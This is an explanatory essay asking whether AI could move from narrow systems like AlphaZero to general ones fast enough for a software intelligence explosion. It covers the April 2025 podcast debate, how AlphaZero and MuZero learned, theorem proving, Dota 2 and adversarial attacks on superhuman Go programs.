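# Whether AI progress from narrow systems such as AlphaZero to general ones will be fast enough for a software-driven intelligence explosion

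## What is the argument, and what has to be true for it to work?

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over the research that improves AI software, and years of progress happen in months without more computer chips. How likely it is depends partly on how far a machine that does one thing superbly is from one that can do most things. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, taught itself chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, and came to play all three better than any human, but it never developed into a broader system. The AI systems that now do many kinds of work came from language models. People argue, as they once could have about AlphaZero, that these systems already surpass humans at some hard tasks, that a few fixes will make them general, and that AI that does AI research will then improve itself very fast.

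### Narrow systems, general systems and language models

A narrow system performs well at one kind of task and cannot do others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives chess programs and web search ranking as examples. Narrow systems reached superhuman skill long ago. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape more accurately than the most capable scientists.

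A general system can do, or quickly learn, most of the mental work people do. This is a stricter definition than Bengio and colleagues' definition of "general-purpose AI", which only requires a system to perform a variety of tasks. Any chatbot that summarises reports and writes code meets theirs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that does at least as well as the median person across a very wide range of mental work. The choice of definition matters because a system can have very broad abilities and still lack the one that a whole job depends on.

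A large language model is a neural network, a web of simple connected units, that learns from huge amounts of text. Training adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Compute is the computing power used to train, run or experiment with models.

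Pretraining produces a base model that contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make it useful. They may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Where a computer can check the result, as with a mathematical proof, no human needs to judge it. AlphaZero used reinforcement learning from the start, with rewards based only on the results of its games, whereas a language model is trained on human writing before any reinforcement learning.

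### From Good's machine to a software explosion

The idea that AI could speed up its own development is much older than systems such as AlphaZero. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), describes a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry but did not guess what principles its successors would use.

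Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses people at everything, including machine design. It also doesn't establish how fast progress would be, since each machine might design a better one but take longer to do so than the machine before. Later writers have had to explain how AI becomes good at AI research in the first place, and why AI building better AI, now usually called recursive self-improvement, should get faster with each cycle.

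*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include OpenAI and Anthropic staff as well as academics, defines an intelligence explosion as AI accelerating AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less. The paper concentrates on software because a company can put an improved AI system to work on the next one almost immediately, while better chips have to wait for factories and data centres that take years to build. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, also argues in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that progress could be fast because software doesn't depend on manufacturing. Software here includes training methods, data and the programs that surround a model, as well as the design of the network.

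Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models progress after AI has fully automated AI research, assuming the supply of compute stays fixed. It gives a probability of about 60% that more than three years of progress would then happen in less than one year, and about 20% for more than ten years. The probability of fitting three years of progress into four months is about 40%. These are years of progress at the recent overall pace, and the paper attributes half of that pace to growing compute. Software alone would therefore have to deliver six years' worth of software progress to equal three years of overall progress.

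Three years is a long time in AI. It separated GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that could barely write a few coherent sentences, from the first ChatGPT, and another three years separated ChatGPT from o3, a model that works through problems step by step. The probabilities rest on a good deal of guesswork, and Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers. They also assume that full automation has already arrived, so they don't cover how likely that is or when it might happen.

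Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used different units from Forethought in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which makes his claim sound bolder. The chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* describes automated researchers compressing a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. His decade covers only algorithms, which he took to become about three times as efficient each year, or roughly 100,000 times over ten years. Forethought counts a year of progress as a tenfold gain from all sources together, so Aschenbrenner's decade equals about five of Forethought's years, which is between Forethought's two thresholds and closer to the lower one.

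### The exchange of April 2025

The argument assumes AI that can do the research. Aschenbrenner thought the language models of 2024 were closer to that than they looked. "The raw intelligence is (mostly) there", he wrote of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in the series' opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. In his view, several limits kept the model from using that intelligence. It had no long-term memory, could not operate a computer as an office worker does, mostly answered without thinking first, and knew nothing about the firm or project it was helping. Aschenbrenner called removing such limits "unhobbling" and observed that it often takes only a fraction of the compute that pretraining does.

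In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this view to Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, two former forecasters at the research group Epoch AI who had founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work and in which Patel was an investor. Both guests expected AI to eventually cause explosive economic growth, but they rejected the intelligence explosion. Patel summed up Aschenbrenner's position by calling language models "baby AGIs" held back by their makers, who train them only on text, give them a few minutes' worth of context about a job, and until recently gave them no time to think a question through. Removing these limits ought to be easier than inventing new capabilities.

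Besiroglu replied that someone could have made much the same argument about AlphaZero five years earlier, calling it a "mini AGI" that only needed training on text and some context. He said that this would not have worked, and that people had to rethink how they train models to get the new capabilities.

Patel answered by pointing to how little compute recent advances had required. For ChatGPT, perhaps 1% more compute, spent on post-training, had turned a predictor of internet text into a competent conversational partner. Reasoning had looked like a deep problem too, and the reinforcement learning that produced it also took a small share of total compute. He asked why carrying out long tasks on a computer should be any different.

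Besiroglu answered that these steps look easy only in hindsight. Anyone trying to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have needed tens of thousands of specialised chips, tens of trillions of tokens (the word fragments from which language models learn), and much more efficient ways to run the model, because reinforcement learning makes it produce many long attempts. The final 1% of the work was easy because other people had already done the rest. He thought that agency, the ability to pursue a goal through many actions, might look just as simple in a few years, after a great deal of supporting work that people would forget to count.

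Patel thought the real difference from 2015 was that researchers now have a base to build on, the pretrained model. He suggested that language models might be the main thing that was missing, and that the remaining work is to connect other components to them. Erdil asked why anyone should believe that. He said AlphaZero had also impressed people, precisely because it learned without human knowledge, but attempts to apply its method to mathematics and other fields had gone poorly.

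Besiroglu's point about hindsight is historically sound, but it is less decisive than it seems. The speed of a future explosion depends on the work that remains, and the work of developing pretraining is already done. If the missing abilities are within reach of existing models, it hardly matters how hard those models were to build. His point does matter if a missing ability depends on groundwork that nobody has done yet, such as collecting a kind of data that the internet does not contain.

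The word "unhobbling" is used both for unlocking an ability a model already has and for teaching it a new one, which makes the two hard to tell apart. A model that gets time to reason before it answers may be using an ability it already had, while one that trains on data from an office's email and messaging software, another item on Patel's list, is learning something new. AlphaZero had no language ability to unlock, so training it on text would have meant building most of a different system.

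### Three steps that can fail separately

Put in order, the argument needs three things to be true:

1. Widening: developers can cheaply extend a system's skill from a few kinds of task to many.
2. Coverage: the wider skill takes in AI research, including the parts of it that no automatic test can score.
3. Acceleration: automated AI research speeds itself up.

AlphaZero's history shows that superhuman skill at something people find hard does not guarantee that a system is a few fixes away from generality, so inferring one from the other is a bad argument on its own. But language models won't necessarily stop where AlphaZero did. AlphaZero learned from board positions, while a pretrained model has absorbed writing on nearly every subject, including AI research. Whether that base is broad enough has to be settled by looking at what language models go on to do. At the time of the podcast, Erdil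 could still say that AI systems were unable to book a flight properly. Chan and colleagues have since reported that the best systems of 2026 complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, and that AI writes most of the code inside the companies that develop it. AI systems have plainly become somewhat more general, but that leaves open how many resources this took and how much of it came from unlocking abilities they already had.

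A large part of the argument's appeal is that the AI only has to cover the work of AI research, which takes less than full generality. Aschenbrenner stressed that nobody needs to automate robotics or laboratory biology first. In his description, an AI researcher reads the literature, thinks of ideas, runs experiments on a computer, interprets the results and starts again. An AI that could do this and little else would be enough to start the loop of AI improving AI, and its successors could learn the remaining skills.

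When Patel put this reasoning to him, Erdil objected that the tests on which AI systems do well are compact problems with a clear score, while real research involves huge codebases and vague instructions. A person who did well on such tests would probably make a good researcher, because people who have those skills tend to have the others that research requires, but an AI may not. Automating most of the job is also not enough. If AI takes over 70% of the work, the 30% left to humans soon limits the pace, as Aschenbrenner himself pointed out. He guessed that difficulty automating the last 10% would cause a delay of a couple of years, though a longer one is easy to imagine. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does so in general.

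Progress might not accelerate even if AI did all the research. Better AI acts as a larger and faster research workforce, which produces still better AI. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and testing them takes compute. Besiroglu told Patel that even if thinking were the only input to research, the evidence was ambiguous on whether progress would accelerate. He also suspected that growing compute had driven much of the past progress in software.

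Genewein and colleagues class AlphaZero as a self-improvement loop, since each version's games trained the next, and they cite it as an example of how such loops tend to level off. The comparison is imperfect, because AlphaZero's design stayed the same and only its play improved, while automated researchers would be rewriting the design. Still, it shows that a loop that feeds on its own output can level off, though it may make a lot of progress first. Aschenbrenner argued that going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of a hundred million would probably outweigh diminishing returns for several tenfold gains in efficiency, even if progress could not sustain itself indefinitely.

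## How did AlphaZero learn, and what did it depend on?

AlphaZero improved itself by combining a neural network that evaluated board positions with a search that looked ahead from them. The search used the network's evaluations to find better moves than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's results, and the improved network made the next search stronger.

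DeepMind reached this design in stages. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, first learned to imitate human experts and then improved by playing against itself, a method called self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and started from random play. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported the first results, and *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gave a fuller account.

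### How the search picks a move

The network takes a position as input and produces two outputs. The first is a probability for each possible move, which estimates how good the move is. The second, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, where −1 is a loss, 0 is a draw and +1 is a win. Before training, the strengths of the network's connections are random, so both outputs are useless.

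The search builds a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations, 800 per move in AlphaZero's training. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the result to update the average value of every move on the path. Earlier Go programs had evaluated a position by playing quick games from it to the end, but AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero relied on the network's estimate instead.

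At each position along the path, the search follows the move with the highest score:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, from the viewpoint of the player choosing it. P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of simulations that have already tried it, and N is the number that have tried any move from the same position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. Q favours moves that have led to good positions, while the rest of the formula, the exploration bonus, favours moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried. Each try increases n and shrinks the move's bonus, so whether the search keeps choosing a move eventually depends mainly on its Q.

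Suppose a player has two candidate moves, A and B, and the network strongly prefers A. After 16 simulations, with c set to 1, the invented numbers are:

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Network's probability, P | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Simulations so far, n | 15 | 1 |
| Average value, Q | 0.10 | −0.09 |
| Exploration bonus, P · √16 / (1 + n) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Score | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The search tries B next. B has done worse so far, but one simulation is weak evidence. If this simulation reaches a position worth 0.69, B's average rises to 0.30 and its score to 0.57, while A's score stays near 0.31, so the search keeps exploring B. If the averages then stay at 0.10 and 0.30, about 690 of the 800 simulations will go through B and 110 through A.

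Dividing these counts by 800 gives the search probabilities, π, which are 0.86 for B and 0.14 for A. In a match, the program plays the move with the most simulations. In training, AlphaGo Zero chose each of the first 30 moves of a game at random in proportion to π, so that the games would vary. It also added random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that even unpromising moves had some chance of being tried.

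### How the network learns from the search

When a training game ends, the rules determine its result, z, which is −1, 0 or +1 for the player whose turn it was. Every position in the game becomes a training example, together with its search probabilities and the result. Training adjusts the network to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π · log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first part is the squared difference between the actual result and the network's estimate. In the second part, p is the network's probability for a move, π is the search's probability for the same move, and Σ sums over all moves. This part is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. In the last part, θ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and λ is a small constant. This part penalises large values of those numbers, which makes the network less likely to fit quirks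 of particular games.

Suppose the player in the example goes on to win, so z is 1, and the network had estimated 0.10. The first part of the loss is 0.81. The second is −(0.14 × log 0.8 + 0.86 × log 0.2), or about 1.42 with natural logarithms. It would drop to 0.69 if the network gave the two moves equal probabilities, and to its minimum of 0.40 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. After many such adjustments, the network gives moves like B higher probabilities from the start, so later searches can use their simulations to look further ahead.

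The loop works because the search plays much better than the network it starts from. Silver and colleagues measured the fully trained AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move. On this scale, a 200-point advantage means winning about 75% of games. If the network had learned only from moves it chose without search, it would have had no better moves to imitate. The network also learns from the results of finished games, which help correct its evaluation of positions that both it and the search misjudge.

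The target also explains how self-play could surpass human skill. The AlphaGo Zero team trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It correctly predicted 54% of professionals' moves, compared with 49% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

### Results and cost

After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

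Silver and colleagues ran AlphaZero's self-play games on 5,000 TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, and trained its network on 16 newer TPUs.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Training games | 44 million | 24 million | 140 million |
| Time to overtake an earlier program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 2 hours (Elmo) | 30 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol) |
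| Opponent in the final match | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version |
| AlphaZero's result | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | won 91.2% of games | won 61% of games |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that relied on evaluation rules experts had refined over many years. AlphaZero's training figures for Go are less certain than those for chess and shogi. The 2017 paper gives 34 hours and 21 million games, which differs from the 2018 paper. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, pointed out the discrepancy on a mailing list for Go programmers and asked whether it was a typo.

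AlphaZero won the first chess match with 28 wins and 72 draws, but ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* recounts objections to how much memory Stockfish had and to the time limit of one minute per move. The 2018 match addressed most of these objections with 1,000 games, three hours per player plus 15 seconds a move, and the same number of processor cores for Stockfish as in its world championship. AlphaZero won again, and also beat a newer Stockfish and one with a strong library of opening moves. It won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, although it examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million.

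AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on 5,000 chips. The four hours are the best-known figure from this work, but they understate how much computation the learning took. One chip would need more than two years to do the same work. The training was fast because thousands of games could run in parallel.

Other researchers reproduced the method for Go in *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma et al., 2019), using 2,000 graphics chips and about 20 million games. Their program became superhuman after nine days, and an early version won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Yet the program never fully mastered "ladders", long forced sequences of captures that human beginners learn early. AlphaGo Zero learned them late. A ladder can run across the whole board, so judging one requires looking many moves ahead, but a person who grasps the pattern can skip most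 of that work. Even within a single game, the programs learned skills in quite a different order from humans.

### What was general about it

AlphaZero used the same learning algorithm, search and network design for all three games, and nearly all the same settings. The settings that differed were the amount of exploration noise and the schedule for how strongly each round of training changed the network. The network design suited Go best because it looks for local patterns, which in Go mean the same thing anywhere on the board. It also worked in chess, even though a queen can cross the board in one move and a pawn's options depend on its row.

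The trained program was not general. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, starting from random connection strengths, so nothing AlphaZero learned about chess carried over to shogi, a related game in which players also try to trap the enemy king. The chess network took an 8-by-8 board as input and had 4,672 outputs for moves, whereas the Go network took a 19-by-19 board and had 362, so a Go position would not have fitted into the chess network.

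Sharing knowledge between games takes a different design. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) used networks that can handle boards of different sizes, trained in a similar way to AlphaZero. Some could play a new game or variant without further training, and others could after some extra practice, but the paper still calls transfer between games a challenging problem with limited successes. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the history of game-playing programs as progress from narrow intelligence "towards somewhat more general intelligence". That is a fair description of the algorithms, which needed less and less expert knowledge about each game, although the programs they produced were still as narrow as Deep Blue.

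### Five conditions

Silver and colleagues described their approach as most directly applicable to "zero-sum games of perfect information", in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see everything. They also listed the knowledge they had built in, such as the rules and the shape of the board. Together with the way training worked, this gives five conditions that AlphaZero depended on:

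1. Exact rules that a computer can run. The search explores positions that never arise in the actual game. For each, it needs the legal moves, the position that follows from each move, and whether the game is over. A short program can supply all this for chess without a single error.
2. A clear result. The rules decide who won, so no person has to judge millions of games. Even Go needed an adjustment, because the usual human scoring methods are ambiguous if play stops before the borders between territories are settled. AlphaGo Zero trained with a scoring system that gives a definite answer for any final position.
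3. A limited set of moves. The network has a separate output for every move it might make. Shogi had the most, at 11,259, and the search could concentrate on the few that looked promising.
4. An opponent at the program's own level. A beginner who loses every game to a champion gets the same result whatever they try, and so learns little about which moves were better. Self-play supplies an opponent that improves at the same rate as the learner. The balance can still break down: early in training, Tian and colleagues found that their network overrated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the games became less varied. They corrected this by training on equal numbers of wins for each colour.
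5. Millions of cheap games. AlphaZero played about 1,400 games of chess a second during training. A person who played ten games a day for 80 years would finish fewer than 300,000, which AlphaZero got through in under four minutes.

These conditions are properties of the games. Unhobbling AlphaZero by giving it more tools or time would not have supplied a simulator or a scoring rule for a task that lacked one. Someone would have had to build them or find a method that didn't need them.

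### MuZero and the need for rules

DeepMind found a way to do without one of the conditions, a search that is given the rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero, which learned to predict the consequences of its moves. AlphaZero's search used the rules to produce the position after each move, exclude illegal moves and recognise when a game had ended. MuZero's search used a learned model for all three.

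The model has three parts. The first turns the current board, or the image on a video game screen, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any points scored. The third takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and an expected result, as AlphaZero's network did from a board. The search can look several moves ahead without using the game's rules by applying the model repeatedly.

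To train the model, MuZero takes a stretch of a game it has played and runs its predictions forward for five moves. At each step, it compares the predicted points, results and move probabilities with the points it scored, what happened later in the game, and the probabilities from its search. The hidden state only has to contain what these predictions require, so it doesn't have to look like a board, and the model doesn't have to reproduce every detail of a screen. Illegal moves need little special handling, because they never occur in the games and the network soon stops predicting them.

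MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also set a new record across 57 Atari video games, where its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, after subtracting the score of random play from both. These games have a single player and award points during play, so MuZero could learn them without an evenly matched opponent and without waiting until the end of a game for feedback.

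However, looking further ahead helps only as long as the model's predictions are accurate, and MuZero's learned model was less reliable on Atari than in Go. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger when it searched for up to 100 times as long as in training. On Atari, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attributed to a less accurate model.

MuZero still needed a game to practise in. The real game applied the rules at every turn, supplied the legal moves for the current position, and kept score. MuZero chose its moves from a fixed list, which had 18 entries on Atari. The method did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker, and its model assumed that a move in a given position always has the same effect, leaving chance events for later work.

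MuZero still needed an enormous amount of practice. Its record Atari scores took 20 billion frames per game, equal to more than ten years of continuous play. A version trained on a hundredth as many frames, or about 39 days of play, had a median score seven times the human level. Learning also depended on a score that responded to what the program did. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must get through a long series of obstacles before earning any points, human testers averaged 4,753 points and MuZero scored zero.

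## Why did AlphaZero not become a general system?

Most of the people who argued about AlphaGo Zero in 2017 did not expect it to become a general system, but they disagreed about what it implied about how soon one might be built.

### What people expected

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had debated the intelligence explosion, or "foom", with the economist Robin Hanson years earlier. Hanson thought AI would advance through accumulated knowledge about each field and specialised components that many companies would build and sell to one another. Yudkowsky thought architecture, the basic design of the system, mattered more.

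In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. He argued that it played better without centuries of human Go theory, and that one laboratory had pulled far ahead of everyone else with a design that needed few specialised parts. Computer Go had also gone from hopeless against professionals to far beyond them in about two years without any AI redesigning itself, so something that looked like foom did not require self-improvement. He anticipated the objection that Go is a closed world in which a program can practise against itself, and answered that humans had also had everything they needed to learn Go, and it had taken them centuries. But he added that "AlphaGo clearly isn't a general AI".

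Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple tools that outperform humans at specific tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. In his experience, software that does broad work combines many such tools, and most of the difficulty lies in managing the complexity of the combination. He therefore saw the discovery of another tool as little evidence about whether a final one would ever be enough for broad work. He cared about how fast a single system could gain on the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the economy, and AlphaGo Zero had done so at only one task.

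Hanson had the stronger argument about breadth, since AlphaGo Zero's record provided no evidence on that question. Yudkowsky's point about simple designs has held up better than Hanson's reply would suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting under the post a few years later, observed that much the same was true of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, where a plain design and a lot of compute beat more specialised programs. But those models learned from human writing, which is the accumulated knowledge that Hanson thought AI would need. The speed of the jump in Go may also be a poor guide to progress elsewhere. A later commenter on Yudkowsky's argument pointed out that Go was not a competitive industry, and a well-funded laboratory can leap further in a field where few others are trying.

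In 2017, one reader expected the method to work on chess with almost no changes, while another thought a program like Stockfish would out-search it on equal hardware. DeepMind tested these forecasts about six weeks later, when it published AlphaZero's first chess results. The first reader had also named several conditions it depended on, so the method's limits were visible at the time.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) reported that DeepMind's team had suggested its techniques might help to explain how proteins fold, and that Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI thought self-play might train dialogue systems. It also quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise readily because games are "a very, very unusual thing". None of them forecast that AlphaZero needed only text and context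 to become general. That idea comes from Besiroglu, who told Patel in 2025 that a person could have said it, so it is an analogy made in hindsight rather than a record of a failed prediction.

According to a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), the young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years for a computer to beat the champion, and that machine could only play chess. The 1983 history was written in hindsight, and Muehlhauser, who checked early AI forecasts against their original sources, found that later writers often exaggerate the optimism of the period. Still, researchers who held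 this hope were making the mistake that Erdil later warned of with AI's test scores, which is to assume that abilities that go together in people must also go together in a machine.

### Theorem proving

Mathematics looked like a natural next step, because a computer can check a formal proof as surely as it can score a game. In *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018) treated proof as a one-player game. The position is an unfinished proof, a move is a single logical inference, and the program wins by closing every branch of the proof. Their system, rlCoP, searched through possible inferences much as AlphaZero searches through moves. After each round of attempts, it learned to predict which inferences were promising and which positions were likely to lead to a proof.

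The team took 32,524 problems from a library of formal mathematics, trained on nine tenths of them and tested on the other 3,252. Every program could make up to 200,000 inferences per problem.

| Program | Test problems proved |
|---|---|
| Random inferences | 431 |
| Search without learning | 804 |
| mlCoP, a conventional prover | 1,143 |
| rlCoP after 1 round of learning | 1,354 |
| rlCoP after 5 rounds | 1,624 |
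| rlCoP after 10 rounds | 1,621 |

At its best, rlCoP proved 42% more problems than mlCoP, the conventional prover, in a field where published improvements usually ranged from 3% to 10%. rlCoP made inferences at only a quarter of mlCoP's speed, but this does not cancel the gain, because even with twenty times as many inferences, mlCoP proved only about 20% more problems across the whole collection.

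Yet learning stalled after about five rounds with half of the test problems unproved, even though existing provers had already solved every problem in the collection when given more time and a variety of strategies. A likely reason is that a theorem prover has a fixed list of problems instead of an opponent that improves along with it. A failed attempt scores zero whether its ideas were good or bad, whereas a decisive game of Go always has a winning side to learn from. *Prolog Technology Reinforcement Learning Prover* (2020), which built on this work, found that training the move predictor on all attempts had introduced a lot of noise, and that training it only on successful ones gave significantly better results.

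AlphaZero's method of learning directly from the raw position also did not carry over to theorem proving. Kaliszyk and colleagues briefly tried deep neural networks, found them no better than simpler methods that used hand-designed descriptions of each formula, and chose the simpler methods because they ran faster. They still concluded that reinforcement learning was a "very viable" way to build general problem solvers for mathematics and the hard sciences. Erdil's remark that the approach did not work very well on mathematics is fair compared with a trained mathematician but too harsh compared with the theorem provers of 2018.

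### Video games and robots

Dota 2 was a much larger test of self-play. Two teams of five heroes fight over a map that neither side can fully see. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which made about 20,000 decisions per game, each from at least 8,000 options. It learned by playing against current and older copies of itself, but without AlphaZero's search. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although people abandoned 3,140 of those games.

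OpenAI had to tailor much of the system to the game. The system could handle 17 of the 117 heroes. Hand-written scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items, and the network received lists of numbers describing the game instead of the picture on the screen. Because a win comes only after about 45 minutes, team members who knew the game designed a reward that also gave credit for things such as collecting resources. During the ten months of training, engineers performed "surgery" more than twenty times, adjusting the network so that it could keep its skill after a change to the game or to their own code. The network's skill survived these modest changes, but people had to work out how to fit each one into the network.

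AI had not yet mastered StarCraft II, a war game in which players can't see the whole map, when Quanta Magazine's article first appeared in February 2018. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top human league the following year, having first learned from recordings of human games. Patel later cited StarCraft as evidence that AI could pursue a goal over a long period. Erdil replied that the skill was limited to one narrow environment, and that AI still seemed very far from being able to download an unfamiliar game and play it, as most people can.

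Other projects aimed at breadth directly. IMPALA, a DeepMind system from 2018, learned 57 Atari games and 30 three-dimensional levels, and practice on one game seemed to help with others. DeepMind's Gato (2022) used a single network for 604 tasks. With the same connection strengths, it could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) explains that Gato turned every kind of observation and action into tokens and processed them with a transformer, the network design behind language models. Gato learned to imitate recorded behaviour, so it was more like a language model than like AlphaZero.

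One network for many tasks is useful mainly if learning one task helps with the rest. According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on AI that acts in physical or simulated spaces, one such network, Gato, did not yet fully benefit from learning tasks together, though its developers hoped that greater scale would change this. Training such agents from scratch also took a lot of computation, and researchers turned to models already trained on text and images, as *Making Universal Policies Universal* describes. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) adapted one of these models to handle objects, navigate, play video games and operate computer interfaces. In simulated rooms it had not seen before, the agent picked up objects with 83% success, better than a specialist trained by reinforcement learning with access to the simulator's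 exact state. Broad agents thus came from adding actions to language models rather than from adding language to game-playing systems.

### A blind spot within Go

AlphaZero-style training can leave gaps even in the one game a program has mastered. KataGo, a Go program that trains in much the same way, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. It learned to lure KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, and then to surround the group. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to save the stones.

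The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move. Yet the adversary loses to most amateurs. Human experts can learn its strategy and use it without a computer. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists five other strong programs that are vulnerable to the strategy, including ELF OpenGo, which never fully mastered ladders. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate experiment in which an adversary beat a replica of AlphaZero in 65% of games when the replica ran 800 simulations per move.

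*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was one KataGo's developer had already introduced, adding practice games that started from hand-written examples of the ring. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against it. For the third, they built a new Go program on a transformer in case the usual network design was to blame. Each trained defence stopped the original attack but failed against newly trained adversaries.

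| KataGo's defence | Adversary's wins | KataGo's simulations per move | Compute to train the adversary, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 4,096 | under 14% |
| Practice on hand-written positions | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final adversary | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 | under 5% |

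All the attacks were variations on the ring except the one in the second row, which involved giving KataGo's opponent two stones. People find the ring variations about equally easy to defend against. The nearly superhuman transformer program also lost to ring attacks, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that self-play itself was a likely cause.

KataGo's developer gave a more specific explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. Self-play explores ordinary fights between large groups reasonably well, but it rarely produces rings, and what the network learns from ordinary fights does not transfer to rings well enough. A beginner who understands that a group without free space dies can apply the idea to a group of any shape. KataGo had learned something that worked in almost all the positions its own games reached, so its results overstated how general its understanding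 was, even of Go. Language models also fail on inputs designed to fool them, so this failure doesn't by itself separate narrow systems from general ones. But it weakens the case for inferring a small general intelligence from superhuman results.

### Training AlphaZero on text

If someone in 2018 had tried to train AlphaZero on text and give it context, as Besiroglu described, computing power would not have been the first obstacle. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview with a former Google robotics researcher who had rebuilt AlphaGo, Patel put AlphaGo Zero's training at about 3 × 10²³ operations, far more than any other AI model of its time. GPT-3, a language model that could write on almost any subject, used about as much computing power in 2020.

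Turning AlphaZero into a general system would have required a different network, because AlphaZero's could not take in or produce words. For the same reason, it could not have used context about a job. Engineers could have built a network that reads and writes tokens, but AlphaZero's learned weights would not have helped, since they did not even carry over from chess to shogi.

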